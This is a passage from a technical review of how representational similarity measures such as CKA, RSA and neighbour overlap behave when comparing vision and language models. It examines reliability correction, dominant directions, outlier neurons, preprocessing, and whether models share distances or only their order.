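| Pythia-6.9B | 0.407 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.171 | 0.350 | 0.546 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.283 | 0.439 | 0.642 | 0.139 | 0.295 | 0.524 |
| BLOOM-7B1 | 0.190 | 0.346 | 0.547 | 0.075 | 0.240 | 0.350 |

MiniLM-L6 has only 22 million parameters, but it had the highest raw score of all 16 models on both datasets. Its developers trained it to produce similar representations for sentences with similar meanings, so it is less affected by wording. After correction, it scored below all five Pythia models on both datasets, although the gap with most of them was very small on COCO.

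The correction also changes how alignment varies with model size. In the Pythia family, raw alignment and reliability both fell as the models grew, but corrected alignment rose slightly on COCO and stayed flat on MSR-VTT. In the BLOOM family, raw alignment on COCO rose with size, and better reliability accounted for about two thirds of that increase on a logarithmic scale. When raw alignment rises with size, part of the reason may therefore be that larger models respond more consistently to different descriptions of the same scene.

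One of Kutlu's predictions failed. Averaging was expected to shrink the gap between the Pythia and Qwen2.5 families on MSR-VTT, but the gap grew from 0.070 to 0.080. The ratio between the two families' scores did shrink, from about 1.60 to 1.19. Kutlu concedes that the ratio would have been the better choice, because reliability multiplies the score.

The corrected score becomes unstable when reliability is very low. At the fifth layer of Pythia-160M, dividing by a reliability below 0.01 turned a raw CKA of 0.004 into a corrected value of 0.919. The corrected score also depends on which layer is chosen. Kutlu picked layers by their raw CKA on a separate set of images, and for BLOOM-7B1 an earlier layer would have given a corrected score of 0.650 on those images instead of 0.556.

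Whether to correct for low reliability depends on the claim being tested. A language model is trained to predict words, so its sensitivity to wording isn't a defect. The resulting low reliability should count as disagreement if the claim is that two models represent each item in the same way, but not if the claim is that they agree about the scenes behind the items. The Platonic hypothesis concerns the world behind the data, so the corrected score seems more relevant to it, as long as reliability is high enough to estimate that score.

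### Two models that read the same caption

Caption-specific details lower the agreement between an image model and a language model, but they raise the agreement between two language models that receive the same caption. On COCO, the median raw CKA over all pairs of Kutlu's language models was 0.574 when both received the same caption and 0.193 when they received different captions of the same photograph. On MSR-VTT, the corresponding medians were 0.525 and 0.070.

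Giving two language models identical text raises the same-modality ceiling, because their similarity score then includes agreement about wording that no vision model could share. This makes image-to-text agreement look worse by comparison. Kutlu therefore gives the two models different captions and corrects the scores for reliability. The median score between language models was then 0.865 on COCO and 0.763 on MSR-VTT, still well above the corrected scores between language and vision models.

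How close language models come to matching the similarity between vision models depends on the dataset. On COCO, DINOv2-giant had a CKA of 0.679 with the most similar vision model from another family, and its corrected CKA with Pythia-6.9B was almost as high, at 0.672. On MSR-VTT, the corresponding figures were 0.684 and 0.546. The planned COCO test, which averaged the gap over three language models, was inconclusive because BLOOM-7B1 scored so far below the other two.

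A longer caption can add details that short ones never mention, whereas averaging cancels the differences between captions. Koepke and colleagues replaced the 1,024 Wikipedia captions with machine-written descriptions of increasing length. Agreement with the vision model rose from 0.48 to 0.64 under RSA and from 0.66 to 0.82 under CKA, but levelled off at about 250 words. Agreement between language models from different families was also lower with the original captions (an RSA of 0.75) than with the machine-written text (at least 0.92). Short captions clearly hide some agreement. The levelling-off suggests that missing detail doesn't fully explain the remaining gap, though even a long description reflects one set of choices about emphasis and wording.

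### Several captions for one image

The standard comparison pairs each image with exactly one caption, although an image can have many fitting captions and a caption many fitting images. Koepke and colleagues tested the effect of including these extra matches in the test set. They used CycleReward, a dataset with 12 generated images for each text prompt and 11 generated captions for each real photograph, and added the extra images or captions to the pool of possible neighbours one at a time.

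| Extra items | Neighbour overlap, k = 10 | CKA | RSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| More images per caption | fell from 0.119 to 0.012 | 0.63–0.66 | 0.56–0.59 |
| More captions per image | fell from 0.110 to 0.008 | 0.47–0.50 | 0.37–0.40 |

Neighbour overlap fell by a factor of ten or more, while CKA and RSA hardly changed. The drop comes from how neighbour overlap treats items that share a source. A generated image may have 11 others from the same prompt, and these are likely to fill all ten neighbour places in the vision model. On the text side, the prompt counts only once, and the procedure excludes it because it belongs to the query, so the ten nearest texts must come from other prompts. The overlap is then zero, even if the two models agree perfectly about which prompts are alike.

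The Wikipedia data showed the same decline. About a quarter of its images have more than one caption, and 7 percent of its captions belong to more than one image. Koepke and colleagues conclude that the drop reflects a limitation of the measure and is not evidence of weaker alignment. Their fixed-radius version, which merges siblings before comparing neighbour sets, stayed stable on CycleReward.

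CKA stays stable, as Kutlu's formula would predict, because adding captions as separate rows leaves each caption as noisy as before and so doesn't change the reliability. Averaging the captions instead raises the score. For Pythia-6.9B, neighbour overlap on COCO rose from 0.118 with one caption to 0.211 with the average of five. This resolves an apparent conflict with He, Trott and Khosla, who reported in 2025 that averaging several examples of a concept increases alignment. Extra captions can raise or lower neighbour overlap, depending on whether a researcher treats them as repeated measurements of one item or as new items.

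### Common and rare words

Subject matter also affects scores. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* reports that text models represent common words more similarly than rare ones. The researchers ranked English words by frequency and moved a window of 500 words down the list, 250 at a time. In each window they measured the neighbour overlap between language models and text-embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector. As the words became rarer, overlap fell roughly linearly with 1/√f, where f is word frequency.

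One would expect a straight line if each model has to estimate a word's representation from the examples in its training data. The error of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a word that is 100 times as common has about a tenth of the error. Unlike the noise in captions, this error is fixed in the model's weights, so averaging over more test inputs for the same word may not remove it.

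The trend persisted when the researchers used only words that every model processes as a single token, and when they used only nouns, only verbs or only adjectives. Those controls don't account for how tightly the words in each window cluster, which also affects neighbour overlap. The experiment compared text models with each other, so it doesn't show how large the effect is between images and captions. If the effect carries over, a test set of dogs and cars will give higher scores than one of rare beetles for the same pair of models.

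## Scores set by a few directions or a few inputs

Even when the chance baseline is zero and the captions describe the images well, a similarity score can depend almost entirely on one direction of a representation or on a few unusual inputs. The score can then be near 1 or near 0 depending on whether the representations agree on that direction or those inputs, and how well they match elsewhere barely affects it.

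### How CKA weights directions

Kornblith and colleagues write linear CKA as a sum over pairs of principal directions:

CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢ Σⱼ λᵢμⱼ⟨uᵢ, vⱼ⟩² / √(Σᵢ λᵢ² · Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Here λᵢ is the variance of X along its i-th principal direction, and uᵢ lists the inputs' positions along that direction, scaled to length 1; μⱼ and vⱼ are the same quantities for Y. The squared term is 1 if the two directions arrange the inputs identically and 0 if they are uncorrelated. If both directions in a pair have ten times the variance, the pair counts a hundred times as much.

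Suppose X and Y each have one direction with a variance of 100 and 100 directions with a variance of 1. The two strong directions match perfectly, and every other pair is uncorrelated, so half of the variance in each network is unrelated to anything in the other. The numerator of CKA is 100 × 100 = 10,000 and the denominator is 100² + 100 × 1² = 10,100, so CKA is 0.99. The average squared canonical correlation, which counts all 101 directions equally, is 0.01. If the 100 weak directions match and the strong ones don't, CKA is 0.01 and the average squared canonical correlation is 0.99.

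Correcting for chance makes almost no difference here, because the effective dimension is about 4, which gives a baseline of only 0.004 with 1,024 inputs. The strong directions do match, so the 0.99 is misleading only if it is taken to describe the whole representation. Neighbour overlap would be much lower, because each input has hundreds of others about equally close to it along the shared direction, and the unrelated directions determine which of them are nearest.

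### Images with blue backgrounds

Trained networks can have directions this dominant. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* (2020) compared all the layers within single image-recognition networks and found that very wide or deep ones contain a "block", a long run of consecutive layers with CKA scores close to 1. In these layers, the first principal component explains much of the variance, and the layers share this component. The sum above then reduces to a single term, the squared cosine between u₁ and v₁. Each layer still applies a nonlinear transformation to its input, so the high scores do not mean that the layers do nothing.

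In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) measured how far each test image lay along the dominant component, to find the inputs responsible for it. Most values were small, but a few were orders of magnitude above the median. In one 164-layer network trained on CIFAR-10, the extreme images all had blue backgrounds. In a second network, identical except for its random seed, they had white backgrounds. In the first network, plain blue images made by copying one corner pixel across the whole picture produced even stronger activations than the originals, and plain white ones had much less effect, while the second network showed the reverse.

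When the researchers left out the 10 percent of test images that lay furthest along the component, the block disappeared in all three training runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 percent was enough. A few images can have this much influence because CKA depends on squared lengths. If 10 inputs out of 1,000 have representations 30 times as long as the others, they contribute 90 percent of the total squared length.

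Dominant images make the layers of the block look alike within a network. But if blue images dominate one network and white images dominate another, the two networks' layers look very different, even if both networks treat the remaining images similarly. Blocks appear in networks that are large relative to their training set, so dominant inputs can lower CKA between networks as they get larger, whereas chance similarity raises it. Nguyen and colleagues found this problem while using an unbiased estimator throughout, so debiasing does not remove it.

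The networks did not seem to need the dominant component. Randomly altering the colours of the training images reduced the block, and a penalty on the first principal component eliminated it without harming performance on new images.

### Shifting part of a representation

A theorem explains how much damage such inputs can do. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, start with a centred representation X and make a copy. In the copy, a fraction ρ of the inputs stay where they are, and all the others move a distance c in the same direction. As c grows, nearly all the variance in the copy comes from the gap between the two groups. The copy is then effectively one-dimensional, and its single direction records only which group an input belongs to. The CKA between X and the copy approaches

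ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖² / (average of ‖x‖²) · √PR(X)

where m is the average representation of the inputs that stayed and PR(X) is the effective dimension.

Shifting every input equally doesn't change CKA, so moving one input has the same effect as moving all the others the opposite way. The formula therefore also covers a single outlier. If the outlier started at a typical distance from the centre, the limit is √PR(X)/(n − 1), which is the chance baseline for comparing X with a one-dimensional representation. One input can therefore lower the score of two otherwise identical representations to chance. With 10,000 inputs and an effective dimension of 50, the limit is 0.0007.

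However, the outlier has to move a long way. In the same example, if it moves in a direction that the other inputs don't use, CKA is still 0.71 after it has moved about 38 times the typical length of a representation.

Moving a larger group of points lowers CKA much faster. Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and shifted one cube away from the other. CKA soon fell below 0.2, even though the arrangement within each cube stayed the same and the cubes remained separate. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11. They also took a small image network trained on CIFAR-10 and shifted its last-hidden-layer representations of all the images in one class, without crossing the boundaries between classes. CKA between the original and shifted representations fell to about zero, although the same linear classifier was still more than 90 percent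 accurate on both.

In the cube test, replacing inner products with RBF kernels, which compare inputs using a function that decreases with distance, helped only when the function decreased very quickly. CKA then reflects only close neighbours, and Kornblith and colleagues had found that this setting was worse at matching layers across networks.

### Choosing the score in advance

Davari and colleagues then trained a network to have whatever CKA scores they chose. They started from a trained network and optimised it to keep its outputs close to the original ones while bringing the CKA between every pair of its layers close to a target. Whenever accuracy dropped too far, the procedure gave the CKA targets less weight.

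| Target for the network's layers | Accuracy, linear CKA | Accuracy, RBF CKA |
|---|---|---|
| None (original network) | 85.9% | 85.9% |
| First and last layers alike | 85.4% | 85.5% |
| All layers alike | 85.5% | 85.4% |
| All layers different | 85.4% | 84.3% |

They could even make the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree or a carrot while accuracy stayed above 85 percent. In another test, they gave wide networks the grid of a narrow one, which removed the block structure and changed accuracy by about half a percentage point at most. In a manipulated network they inspected, the optimisation had pushed some images of a single class away from all the other images. They had not specified this shift, but it is the kind the theorem describes.

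These experiments show that networks with nearly the same accuracy can have almost any CKA score, but not that ordinary training produces such extreme cases. The manipulated networks also did have different representations, so a change in CKA was appropriate. Davari and colleagues say they do not want to discredit CKA and that the troublesome shifts may never arise in many applications. They urge particular caution with downloaded models whose training is unknown, and most models in studies of convergence are of this kind. *Manifold Approximation leads to Robust Kernel Alignment* (2025) cites such doubts about CKA's reliability and proposes a modified version that first approximates the curved surface on which the data lie.

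### Rogue dimensions in language models

In language models, the dominant direction can be a single neuron. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, examined cosine similarity, which neighbour overlap and many versions of RSA rely on. The cosine of two representations is a sum with one term per neuron, so each neuron's contribution is easy to calculate. They calculated these contributions for 500,000 random pairs of tokens from Wikipedia in four models, each with 768 neurons per layer. In two late layers of XLNet, one neuron contributed at least 99 percent of the average cosine. Its mean activation in the final layer was 180, while the other neurons averaged close to zero with a standard deviation of 0.77.

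A neuron with a large but constant activation would make every pair look similar without changing which pairs are most similar. To rule this out, Timkey and van Schijndel removed the largest contributors and recomputed the cosines. The table shows the share of variance in the original cosines that the new ones explained.

| Model and layer | One neuron removed | Three removed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 82% | 23% |
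| BERT, layer 11 | 5% | 5% |
| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 57% | 30% |
| XLNet, layer 12 | 3% | 2% |
| Word2Vec (an older model with one fixed vector per word) | 99.8% | 99% |

In BERT and XLNet, removing one neuron out of 768 almost completely changed which tokens counted as similar. Euclidean distance gave similar results. Subtracting the mean is not enough to fix this, because these neurons also have very high variance. In the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, it lowered the average cosine, but the same few neurons still dominated the differences between pairs.

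The researchers also set each neuron to zero and measured how much the model's predictions changed. The neurons that dominated the cosine did not have a similarly large effect on predictions, and removing them from GPT-2 and XLNet barely changed the predictions at all. Many of these neurons responded mainly to full stops or to the first token of a text. Two models might therefore receive a high similarity score largely because both respond strongly to punctuation.

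Later work attributes a more useful role to such neurons. *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency* (Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues, 2022) links them to token frequency. *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic* (Macocco, Graichen and colleagues) finds that many modern language models have last-layer neurons with extreme activations, which implement a simple rule of predicting frequent words. Other neurons counterbalance this rule when a frequent word would not fit the context. The two results are compatible if some dominant neurons matter and others don't, so a high activation alone is not a good reason to discard a neuron.

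### Three directions behind image-to-text agreement

Koepke and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on image and language models. They used ImageNet photographs with machine-written captions of about 500 words, and reduced the representations of a DINOv2 vision model and an OpenLLaMA language model to their strongest principal directions. They then added the weaker directions back in steps, recomputing the scores each time.

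The top three directions accounted for 27 percent of the variance in one model and 31 percent in the other, but 80 percent of the weight in linear CKA. With only these three, RSA between the two models was 0.75, its highest value. It dropped to 0.55 when all the directions were included, whereas CKA dropped by only 0.01. Across twelve language models, RSA on individual images fell by 0.10 to 0.25 from its peak, which was almost always at three directions.

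The RSA score drops because many distances are nearly equal, and the weak directions determine their order. RSA may therefore give too much importance to noise. Koepke and colleagues reply that each model's agreement with its own full representation keeps rising as directions are added. But this agreement would rise even if the weak directions were pure noise, because the reduced representation eventually becomes identical to the full one.

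The comparison within modalities is more convincing. Including the weak directions lowered RSA from its peak by only 0.02 between two vision models and by 0.003 between two language models. Independent noise in each model would have lowered these scores too. However, the agreement between the language models may partly reflect wording, since both read the same captions.

This helps explain why image-to-text agreement came much closer to the vision ceiling under CKA (83–92 percent) than under RSA (51–58 percent). The CKA range comes from calibrated CKA with an RBF kernel, so the 80 percent figure for linear CKA does not apply to it exactly. Still, two models can have a CKA close to the ceiling when they agree on a few broad contrasts but arrange much of the rest differently.

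When Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately within each ImageNet class, image-to-text agreement reached 77–85 percent of the vision ceiling, a larger share than for all images together. This does not fit neatly with their description of the gap as largest for fine structure. Fewer than 0.1 percent of the pairs in the full comparison come from the same class, so the low overall score mostly reflects distances between images of different classes. Replacing each class with its average representation raised RSA to 0.79, compared with 0.94 for the least similar pair of vision models. Much of the disagreement therefore seems to come from how individual images differ from their class average, which also changes their distances to other classes.

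### What preprocessing removes

Researchers can reduce the influence of dominant directions before computing a score. The mildest way is to subtract the average representation from each input's representation and rescale the result to length 1. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* tested this on 30 sets of representations from text, image and image–text models, using ten random samples of 1,000 COCO items. Neighbour overlap rose for every pair of sets, and agreement rose for nearly all pairs with other measures and on two further datasets.

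The paper's explanation is that each model adds its own bias to every representation, and the average captures part of it. Suppose every representation has a common part of length 3 and an individual part of length 1 at right angles to it. The cosine of two inputs is then 0.9 if their individual parts are unrelated and 0.8 if they are opposite. After centring, the cosines are 0 and −1. Before centring, the common part kept all the cosines between 0.8 and 1, where small variations in its length could change their order.

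Subtracting the average does not change the distances between inputs, so by itself it discards nothing about how they differ. But it makes the representation depend on the test set. If all the images show dogs, the average includes whatever the model uses to represent dogs in general, so the score no longer reflects whether two models represent dogs in general the same way.

Rescaling each representation to length 1 removes more than centring does. CKA already centres the data, so for CKA the improvement must come from the rescaling. Rescaling stops an input from dominating merely because its representation is long, but it also discards any information in the length. It also doesn't always solve the problem of dominant inputs. Nguyen and colleagues still found blocks when they used cosines, though weaker ones, presumably because the representations of the dominant images also point in similar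 directions.

A stronger option is standardisation, which subtracts each neuron's mean activation and divides by its standard deviation. Timkey and van Schijndel compared cosine similarities between words with human ratings on four datasets. Standardising improved the match in almost every layer of all four models, and the final layers then did about as well as the middle ones. A few neurons had been obscuring the information about word meaning in the final layers, which led earlier studies to conclude that those layers represent it poorly.

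Standardising each neuron makes comparisons between networks depend on the choice of axes. Rotating a representation before standardising it gives equal variance to different combinations of neurons, which changes the score. Kornblith and colleagues point out that a measure invariant to both rotations and the separate rescaling of neurons must be invariant to every invertible linear map. Giving all the principal directions equal variance produces this invariance, but it turns CKA into a form of CCA, with the same weakness in wide layers.

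Preprocessing could increase agreement between models by removing real differences between them, so higher agreement is not enough to show that the preprocessing was right. The match with human ratings is better evidence for standardisation because it does not depend on agreement between models.

### The case for weighting by variance

Giving most of the weight to a few strong directions may be justified if they carry most of what a network has learned. Kornblith and colleagues trained ten copies of a small image network from different random weights, then tried to find each layer's counterpart in the other copies by picking the most similar layer. Linear CKA picked the right layer 99.3 percent of the time. Measures from the CCA family, which give weak directions more influence, were right between 1.4 and 15.1 percent of the time. The directions that two networks shared were mainly the strongest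 ones. The layer before the output had about ten such directions, the same as the number of classes.

For these networks, weighting by variance picked out directions that training produced reliably and that probably mattered for the task. This advantage did not hold in a similar test on transformers, where every measure did reasonably well and one form of CCA was slightly better than linear CKA.

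The main objection is that variance measures how much a representation changes along a direction, not how much the rest of the network uses that change. Davari and colleagues note that a direction has no effect on the next layer if that layer's weights are orthogonal to it. The dominant neuron in XLNet seems close to this case. Deleting a direction and measuring the loss in accuracy tests its importance more directly than measuring its variance.

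The right weighting also depends on the claim. CKA suits the claim that two models share the same main contrasts, such as animals versus vehicles. Agreement in three directions is not enough to show that the models converge on one representation, especially when models of the same modality also agree in weaker directions.

Kornblith and colleagues describe a regularised form of CCA that can be adjusted gradually between counting all directions equally and weighting them by variance, and they leave open which weighting is best. Recomputing the score with different numbers of directions, as Koepke and colleagues did, shows how much it depends on the strongest few. Leaving out the 1 percent of inputs with the longest representations checks for dominant inputs and also takes little computation.

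## Same order of distances or same distances

Dominant directions and extreme inputs can lower CKA between two models. Smoothly stretching the distances between inputs can also lower it, even when the order of those distances stays the same. Whether two models that differ by such a stretching have "the same representation" depends on whether that means the same nearest neighbours, the same order of all distances, or the same distances after multiplying them all by one factor.

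### Three notions of sameness

Each notion implies the weaker ones. Multiplying every distance by the same positive number can't change which of two distances is larger, so models with the same distances up to scale also order them identically. Models that order all distances identically also order the distances from each input identically, so each input has the same k nearest neighbours in every such model.

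The reverse implications do not hold. For example, one model might represent four inputs as 0, 1, 3 and 7, and another might represent them as 0, 1, 10 and 1,000.

| Pair of inputs | 1–2 | 2–3 | 1–3 | 3–4 | 2–4 | 1–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance in the first model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 7 |
| Distance in the second model | 1 | 9 | 10 | 990 | 999 | 1,000 |

Both rows increase from left to right, so all the distances are in the same order. Neighbour overlap (for every k) and RSA with Spearman's correlation are therefore both 1. Linear CKA equals 1 only if the distances are proportional, and here it is 0.84.

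Every input can have the same nearest neighbours in two models even when the distances between pairs are ordered differently. Suppose four inputs lie on a line at 0, 1, 10 and 12 in one model and at 0, 2, 10 and 11 in another. For each input, the other three are in the same order from nearest to farthest in both models. But the first two inputs are the closest pair in the first model, and the last two are the closest pair in the second.

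These implications hold only when agreement is perfect. Two representations can have a CKA of 0.99 and still have low neighbour overlap, as the example with one dominant shared direction showed. Shi and colleagues, who set out this hierarchy, therefore judge a test's strength partly by how much deviation from perfect agreement it tolerates.

Two representations can have the same order of distances and still have a CKA far below 0.84. Shi and colleagues start with representations of length 1 and replace each inner product s with e^(β(s − 1)). The squared distance D between two inputs becomes 2(1 − e^(−βD/2)), which increases with D, so the order of all distances stays the same. As β grows, all the distances become nearly equal, and CKA with the original approaches √(PR/(n − 1)), where PR is the original's effective dimension and n is the number of inputs. With an effective dimension of 10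 and 1,024 inputs, this limit is 0.10. Shuffling the inputs doesn't change CKA when all distances are equal, so the chance baseline is also 0.10, and calibrated CKA would be about zero.

Distances can vary this much without changing their order only when there are many dimensions. Shi and colleagues cite a 2014 result by Kleindessner and von Luxburg that, for dense samples in a fixed low dimension, preserving the order of distances nearly determines the distances up to scale. The result does not apply to the stretched representation because it uses as many dimensions as there are inputs. Learned representations also tend to use many dimensions, so a shared order would not show that they share distances.

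### Separating scale from distance

*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* argues that earlier comparisons of local and global measures changed two things at once. Neighbour overlap is local and records only which inputs are neighbours, while CKA is global and depends on distances. Gröger and colleagues found that calibration preserved the trend with model size in neighbour overlap but largely removed it in CKA, and they concluded that models converge locally. But the trend in CKA could have largely disappeared because CKA requires distances to match, rather than because it is global.

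The paper separates the two with four measures:

| | Which inputs are related | Which inputs are related, and how far apart they are |
|---|---|---|
| Local | neighbour overlap | neighbour overlap weighted by distance agreement |
| Global | spanning-tree overlap | spanning-tree overlap weighted by distance agreement |

A minimum spanning tree connects all n inputs with n − 1 links of the smallest total length. One way to build it is to go through the pairs from closest to farthest, adding a link whenever it joins two groups that are not yet connected. For inputs 1 to 4 at positions 0, 1, 3 and 7, this adds 1–2 and 2–3, skips 1–3 because those inputs are already connected, and adds 3–4. Spanning-tree overlap is the share of the n − 1 links that the trees of two models have in common. Under random pairing it averages 2/n, or 0.002 with 1,024 inputs, regardless of layer width.

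The measure is global in that the tree must reach every input. If the inputs form two distant clusters, an input's nearest neighbours may all lie in its own cluster, but at least one link in the tree must cross the gap. Most links can still be short, and the paper does not present the tree as a full description of global geometry.

Building the tree requires only comparisons between distances, so models with the same order of distances have the same tree. Models can have different trees even if each input has the same neighbours in the same order. In an example from Shi and colleagues, four inputs form a rough rectangle with short sides of about 1, a top side of 2 and a bottom side of 2.1. Shortening the bottom side to 1.9 doesn't change the order of any input's neighbours, but the tree now includes the bottom side instead of the top. Models can also have the same tree but different nearest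 neighbours. If the inputs lie on a line, the tree depends only on their left-to-right order, but changing their spacing can change which neighbours are nearest.

The researchers compared 12 language models with 17 vision models on the 1,024 Wikipedia images and captions. For each pair of models, they took the highest score over all layer pairs and calibrated it. All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance on both neighbour overlap and spanning-tree overlap, and both scores generally rose with model size. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs. They conclude that models converge in global as well as local structure, if structure means which inputs are related.

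### How much of the tree is nearest neighbours

A correlation of 0.968 could also mean that the two measures count mostly the same links. Shi and colleagues point out that every spanning tree contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour. When the construction reaches an input's shortest link, that input is still unconnected, so the link always joins two groups.

If q pairs of inputs are each other's nearest neighbours, the n nearest-neighbour links include q duplicates, so n − q are distinct. Since q is at most n/2, these make up at least half of the tree's links. The other q − 1 links are bridges between groups of nearest neighbours. In the tree for 0, 1, 3 and 7, all three links are nearest-neighbour links.

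Shi and colleagues compared the spanning trees of 136 pairs of vision and language models, using 2,047 inputs. Nearest-neighbour links made up a median of 87.5 percent of the shared links at the middle layers and 88.9 percent at the last layers. Spanning-tree overlap was only about 1.2 to 1.3 times the overlap of single nearest neighbours.

The figure of about 88 percent is due more to how spanning trees are built than to these models. Nearest-neighbour links make up 84 to 85 percent of each tree, so even a random selection of its links would consist mostly of them. The 136 pairs used fixed layers, so the percentage may differ somewhat for the 204 pairs, which used the best-matching layers. Still, a measure based on spanning trees can't provide much evidence about global structure that is independent of nearest neighbours.

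The bridges provide a more independent test. Their overlap was above chance in 93 percent of pairs at the middle layers and in all pairs at the last layers, so the models share some structure beyond nearest neighbours. It is still unclear whether larger models share more of it. In the BLOOMZ family, bridge overlap at the last layer had a size trend of 0.57, but the corrected p-value was 0.23.

### Requiring distances to match

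The distance-weighted measures use the same neighbours and tree links as the unweighted ones but give less credit for a shared link if the two models disagree about its length. They first divide each model's distances by their 90th percentile to remove differences in overall scale. If the longer scaled length is r times the shorter, the link counts as r^(−1/τ) instead of 1. A smaller τ reduces the credit more for the same disagreement.

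In the four-input example, both models have the same tree, so the unweighted overlap is 1. If we divide by the largest distance for simplicity, the three links have lengths of 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57 in one model and 0.001, 0.009 and 0.99 in the other. With τ = 1, the weighted overlap is 0.21.

The next table shows the credit for a link whose lengths differ by 10 percent and the average share of the original scores that remained across the 204 pairs. The last two columns give the average rank correlation between language-model size and score within model families.

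| τ | Credit at 10% difference | Neighbour overlap left | Tree overlap left | Size trend, neighbours | Size trend, tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No requirement | 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.91 | 0.77 |
| 1 | 0.91 | 86% | 83% | 0.74 | 0.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39% | 35% | 0.38 | 0.39 |
| 0.01 | below 0.001 | 5.8% | 5.5% | 0.27 | 0.35 |
| 0.001 | below 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.35 | 0.32 |
| 0.0001 | below 0.001 | 0.08% | 0.2% | 0.29 | 0.13 |

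Local and global scores fall almost in parallel until τ is very small. The paper therefore draws its main distinction between shared relations and shared distances rather than between local and global structure. The scores fall in much the same way with cosine similarities, distances adapted to the local shape of the data, or videos with text.

As the researchers acknowledge, the fall in the scores themselves is weak evidence that distances disagree, because a stricter requirement must lower the scores. When τ is small, a link counts only if its two lengths match to within a fraction of about τ, and for most pairs of models the share of such links would be roughly proportional to τ. The 86 percent left at τ = 1 would result if every shared neighbour's distance differed by about 17 percent, which is close agreement only if distances normally vary by much more. Applying the same test to two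 vision models would show how much of the fall is specific to comparing images with text.

The weakening of the size trend is more informative, because multiplying all scores by the same number would leave a rank correlation unchanged. Exact permutation tests confirmed the weakening for both language-model and vision-model size. But random error also flattens trends, and it is severe at the strictest settings. A neighbour overlap of 0.16 on 1,024 inputs is about 1,600 shared neighbours, and 0.08 percent of that is roughly one neighbour. The result at τ = 0.1 is more convincing, because well over a third of the score remains while the trend with language-model size falls from 0.91 to 0.38. The trend with vision-model size hardly changes at that setting, from 0.76 to 0.71 for neighbour overlap.

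### Different objectives, different functions

One possible reason for a shared order without shared distances is that two training objectives make models learn the same relation through different increasing functions. Shi and colleagues prove that this can happen in a simple model of contrastive learning, in which a network learns which items tend to occur together. They compare two objectives:

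- InfoNCE trains a model to pick an item's true partner out of random alternatives. The best solution makes the similarity of two items match the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict, up to scale and a constant.
- The spectral contrastive loss fits the similarity to that ratio itself, without the logarithm.

A logarithm is an increasing function, so both learners order the pairs of items identically. If the InfoNCE learner has squared distances D, the spectral learner's normalised squared distances are 2(1 − e^(−D/2t)), where t is the temperature setting of the InfoNCE objective. This is the stretching function from the earlier example, with β = 1/t. At t = 0.5, squared distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 become 0.79, 1.26 and 1.73, so a fourfold range shrinks to about twofold. More training data brings the two orders into agreement but does not remove the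 difference in distances.

The proof requires a finite set of items, a single co-occurrence relation behind both models' data, and a balance condition under which the probabilities of an item's possible partners have the same normalising constant for every item. The learners must also reach the exact minimum of their objectives and have enough dimensions to represent the solution. Even under these conditions, learners need a great deal of data to agree on the complete order of distances. In simulations with eight test inputs, none of 96 pairs of learners agreed on the complete order after 2²⁸ training examples (about 270 million), and 94 did after 2³⁴ (about 17 billion).

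The prediction failed for ordinary image networks. Shi and colleagues trained networks with the two objectives on 500,000 small images, and all 64 pairs failed their test even for shared neighbours. After a straight-line fit between the two sets of distances, the best increasing function removed a median of only 15 percent of the remaining error, whereas the theorem implies 100 percent. The networks also differed from the theorem's learners in an important way, because spectral training diverged until the researchers limited the length of the representations.

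Pretrained vision and language models fit this explanation even less well. For 136 pairs of models, replacing a straight line with the best increasing function explained a median of only 0.04 percent more of the discrepancy in squared distances at the middle layers and 0.12 percent more at the last layers. Most of what the straight line missed was scatter, meaning that pairs of inputs equally far apart in one model lie at different distances in the other. Scatter also changes the order of distances, so these models do not put distances in the same order.

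### Shared attributes with different strengths

*Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* offers an explanation that allows for scatter. It builds on the description of a representation as a sum of attribute directions. All models encode the same attributes of an input, but with different strengths. If the directions are nearly orthogonal, the similarity of two inputs is approximately the sum of the products of the strengths over the attributes they share.

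Suppose each photograph has two attributes, a subject and a setting, and the query is a dog outdoors. In the table, the squared strengths add up to 1 in every model.

| Model | Squared strengths (subject, setting) | Wolf outdoors | Cat indoors | Car outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.9, 0.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.4, 0.6 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Here "animal" is a single attribute, so the dog, wolf and cat have the same subject. All three models put the wolf nearest to the dog. Models A and B also agree on the order of the other two, though not on the distances, while Model C reverses that order. Different strengths can therefore preserve the closest neighbours while changing both the distances and their order. This is weaker agreement than the contrastive theorem predicts.

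The paper proves a general version. Let m be the number of attributes per input, and suppose every squared strength lies between φ²/m and Φ²/m. Let b be an upper bound on the combined effect of overlapping directions and noise. Then for any γ > 0:

- If two inputs share at least m(2b + γ)/φ² attributes, their similarity is at least b + γ in every model.
- If their similarity is at least b + γ in any model, they share at least mγ/Φ² attributes.

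With m = 100, φ² = 0.5, Φ² = 2, b = 0.1 and γ = 0.2, two inputs that share at least 80 attributes have a similarity of at least 0.3 in every model, and two that share fewer than 10 never reach 0.3. Models can disagree about pairs in between. The theorem guarantees that models agree on a broad group of similar inputs, but not on their order within the group. This is compatible with neighbour overlap falling when researchers add inputs and keep k fixed, because the ten nearest neighbours may then all come from that group.

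The explanation assumes that each input has only a few of the possible attributes, that every model encodes each of them with at least a minimum strength, and that noise is small. It also assumes that the attributes depend only on the input. This last assumption is doubtful for images and captions, since a caption may not mention the setting. A small model may also miss attributes that a large one encodes.

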